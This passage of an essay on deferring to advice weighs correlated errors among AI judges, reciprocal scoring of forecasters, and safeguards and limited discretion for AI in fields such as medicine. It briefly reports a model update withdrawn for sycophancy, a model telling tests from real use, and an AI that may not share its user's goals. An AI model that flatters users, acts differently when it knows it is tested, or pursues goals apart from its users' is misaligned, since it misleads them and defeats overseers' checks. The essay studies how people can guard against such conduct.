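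Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. If k advisers make errors that have an average correlation of r, they provide roughly as much information as

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent advisers. Adding any number of similar models could never raise that above 1/r, or about 2.6.

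When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. However, Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. Some sentences were ambiguous, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in newer models choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies didn't help, because their errors were about as correlated as those of models from the same company.

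Adding weaker models made the panel more independent but not necessarily better. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel's effective size rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and its majority-vote accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. The three models from different companies had reached 93.3% by themselves.

The researchers recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes before counting votes. Where answers can't be checked, those examples have to be proxy questions, so people also need to ask whether advisers share the same mistakes on the questions that matter. Combining opinions can still help a great deal. In the existential risk tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts on the questions that had resolved.

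### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Some forecasts can never be checked, such as how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 under a policy that the government did not adopt. For such questions, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with good forecasting records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get.

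If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and judge well, her best guess at their answer is also her best guess at the truth. But she might not expect that. Suppose three forecasters will win a prize only if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. None of them gains by departing from whichever answer they expect the others to give.

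Karger and colleagues show that if everyone knows one of the three forecasters will always do serious work, and they all expect such work to lead to the same answer, then that answer is the only stable one. Reciprocal scoring therefore still relies on track records, because the forecasters' past results make it reasonable to expect effort and good judgment from them.

In June 2021, the researchers tested the incentive on questions that did resolve, asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than a month ahead. Some could win a bonus for accuracy, others for matching the forecasts of a group of superforecasters, and the rest by lottery. On the main measure, people rewarded for matching superforecasters were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which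 also took into account the ranges people gave, rewards for accuracy worked slightly better.

A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), notes that this experiment did not quite use reciprocal scoring, because the participants predicted a separate group rather than one another. They had no chance to settle on a lazy answer together, so the experiment couldn't show how well the full method prevents that.

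In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order together to help most, preventing more than 40,000 deaths that year. Later research supported parts of the ranking, including the small effect of banning large gatherings. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, though those orders were often less strict than the one the forecasters had considered.

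The forecasters also predicted how many people would actually die, with median forecasts of 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported almost 379,000 deaths in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The teams agreed closely about which policies would work best, but as a group they were much too optimistic about the number of deaths. They had access to the same published models and news stories, so they could make the same mistakes without communicating.

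Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what they alone know. A forecaster who finds an important article in a language few people read will score better by ignoring it if she thinks the other team will miss it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. A large team wouldn't help someone with a truly original idea. In an anonymous survey after the second study, seven of the 19 forecasters who answered said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

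In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios, and for judging which questions are most informative and which explanations most insightful. The existential risk tournament suggests that people may not be very good at predicting one another on these subjects. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk. That mistake would have cost them money under reciprocal scoring, but it would not have shown that they were wrong about AI. The method gives people a reason to think carefully and shows what a group of good forecasters believes, but it cannot confirm that the belief is true.

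### Stakes, reversibility and discretion

How much evidence an adviser should have to provide depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose following good advice gains G and following bad advice loses L, both compared with ignoring it. Following the advice is worthwhile on average only if the probability that it is good exceeds

L/(L + G)

If good advice would help as much as bad advice would harm, deferring is worthwhile when the advice is more than 50% likely to be right. If the harm would be 19 times the benefit, that probability has to exceed 95%.

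People can lower the possible loss by choosing steps they can undo. A council unsure about a new service plan can try it in one district for three months. It would have a much harder time reopening a clinic after selling the building and dismissing the staff. However, being able to reverse a decision helps only if someone would notice that it had gone wrong. If nobody can observe a policy's effects, a bad one may stay in place for decades even though the council could cancel it at any time.

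*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for using AI in high-stakes fields such as medicine, credit and criminal justice. The fallacy is the belief that whether people may use a system should depend on understanding how it works inside. The paper points out that patients trust surgeons without knowing how surgeons' brains work, because hospitals and regulators check surgeons' competence, monitor their results and can stop them from operating.

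One proposal is to give permission for a particular use of a model rather than for the model in general. The same model might be acceptable for drafting letters but not for diagnosing patients by itself. The proposal is based partly on a field experiment in which AI helped consultants on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one beyond its abilities.

Konrad and colleagues would require six things of each use:

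- a defined domain
- independent checks of the system's answers
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing permission

The kind of check depends on the subject. A computer can check a proof, a clinical trial can test a treatment, and decisions about people's rights need review by institutions. A use that lacks even one of the six requirements fails, however well it meets the others. Averaging would hide such a failure, because a system that lacks only a way to appeal would still score five out of six.

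This scoring system records whether each safeguard exists and is well documented, so a use could pass even if the advice was mediocre. Konrad and colleagues accept that passing only makes a use eligible for consideration. Their approach is weakest where answers can't be checked. For example, an appeal can show that officials ignored someone's circumstances, but not whether a forecast for 2100 is right.

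*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses how much discretion to give an AI that may not share its user's goals. In one example, scaled here to 90 patients, a treatment would help 40 and harm 50, but only the AI can tell which patients it would help.

The hospital can set how many patients receive the treatment and limit the patient information the AI gets, but it can't check individual choices. If the AI gets all of that information and chooses 40 patients, its choices could help or harm all of them.

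Suppose the hospital counts each patient helped as +1 and each patient harmed as −1, then gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8. Letting the AI choose 40 patients with full information scores −10, so treating nobody would be better. The hospital could instead let the AI choose only 15 patients and limit its information so that the treatment would help at least a third of any group it can pick out. The treatment then helps all 15 in the best case, and helps five and harms ten in the worst, for totals of 15 and −5. The weighted score is 2.5, so some reliance on the AI is better than none.

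Fudenberg and Liang also consider three age groups in which the treatment helps 44%, 70% and 10% of patients. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it should stop relying on the AI first for the 10% group, then for the 70% group, and last for the 44% group. When the treatment helps only 10% of patients, treating nobody is already a good policy. The AI's advice is most valuable when the known success rate is close to half, because that rate alone doesn't settle whether to treat.

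These calculations require someone to have measured how often the treatment works. There may be no such figure for a one-off political decision, but people can still apply the general idea by letting an adviser choose only among options they already consider acceptable.

### When the system changes

A track record applies to the version of a system that produced it. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored equally well on Epoch's work tasks, but a month later their successors were 17 points apart. Konrad and colleagues mention an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model sycophantic. Someone who had tested only the earlier version would have had no warning of that change.

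A user can keep a private set of questions and give them to each new version of an AI model. Suppose two versions answer the same 200 questions and differ on 20 of them, with the old version right on 15 and the new one right on five. The new version's overall score is five percentage points lower. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the user has reason to investigate before relying on the new version. The questions need replacing from time to time because they may end up in training data.

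Such tests are less informative if a system behaves differently when it recognises them. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro could often distinguish tests from real use, though not quite as well as people could. This is a reason to keep checking a system's ordinary work too, but such checks seem to be uncommon even in medicine. Konrad and colleagues also cite a review in which only 9% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included plans for, or results from, a forward-looking study of performance after release.

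Users also need to know what the tests covered. A label beside each answer might help by showing whether anyone has tested the system on that kind of question, given how much a name and a logo affected people's judgments in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment.

### What narrow limits cost

Critics can object that all these limits lead people to ignore good advice. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that refusing to use AI means giving up whatever it could have contributed, and Logg and colleagues found that people already gave algorithms too little weight. Suppose an AI would be right nine times in ten in a new domain where its user is right six times in ten. A user who ignored it would get 30 fewer answers right per 100 questions than one who followed it.

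But the user doesn't know that in advance. If the AI is just as likely to be right only four times in ten, deferring could either gain 30 right answers per 100 questions or lose 20, for an average gain of five. The user could nearly always tell which kind of AI it was from a test with 20 hidden answers. If the user deferred only when the AI passed, the average gain would be about 15 on every 100 later questions. A temporary limit can therefore make advice more valuable, as long as someone uses the time to run the test.

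The objection is stronger when no test is possible. In this example, a user who can't test the AI should defer to it if mistakes do little harm, because it is better on average. A person choosing a film has little reason to demand six safeguards, and someone facing an emergency with no doctor nearby may have to act on whatever advice is available. Limits should also loosen as evidence accumulates. If a system has done well on the same task for years, a hospital that keeps the same restrictions is ignoring the system's track record.

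### Refusing to defer is also a choice

People who reject an AI's advice on an uncheckable question usually rely on their own judgment, which has no track record there either. Greenblatt makes a similar point about AI safety research, in reply to critics who say experts in the field disagree too strongly for anyone to know whether an AI's judgment is good enough. He argues that human researchers doing the same work would face the same problem, so the objection counts against using AI only if the alternative is a plan that doesn't depend on those researchers.

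He is right that refusing to defer needs a defence too. But if neither the person nor the AI has a relevant record, that isn't a reason to defer completely. The formula for the weight of advice gives equal weight to two judges whose errors are unrelated and equally large. A person who ignores the AI or simply adopts its answer is assuming that one judge is much better than the other.

People can learn a little about how reliable the person and the AI are as judges, even without knowing the right answers. They could ask each of them the same yes-or-no questions twice, in different words and some time apart. A judge who contradicts itself on 30 questions out of 100 must have given at least 30 wrong answers out of 200, or at least 15%. ChatGPT would have done badly on such a test when Krügel and colleagues asked it about sacrificing one person to save five, and many people might do badly too.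 Consistent answers would not show that either judge was right, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

Another defence of independent judgment is that people who all defer to the same system share its mistakes. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question, and each has an independent 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right more than 99% of the time. If they all follow an AI that is right 70% of the time, it will be right only 70% of the time. But people often copy one another. If the voters instead follow five independent commentators, in almost equal numbers, and each commentator is right 55% of the time, the majority will be right about 59% of the time, and following the AI would be better. The strength of this defence therefore depends on how independently people think.

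On some questions, people have information that no adviser can replace. The residents in Yang's example may be no better than an AI at predicting demand or finding the cheapest plan, but they know what they are willing to put up with and what they would give up to avoid a 40-day wait. Whether that wait is acceptable depends partly on those things, so they don't need a track record in forecasting to have a say.
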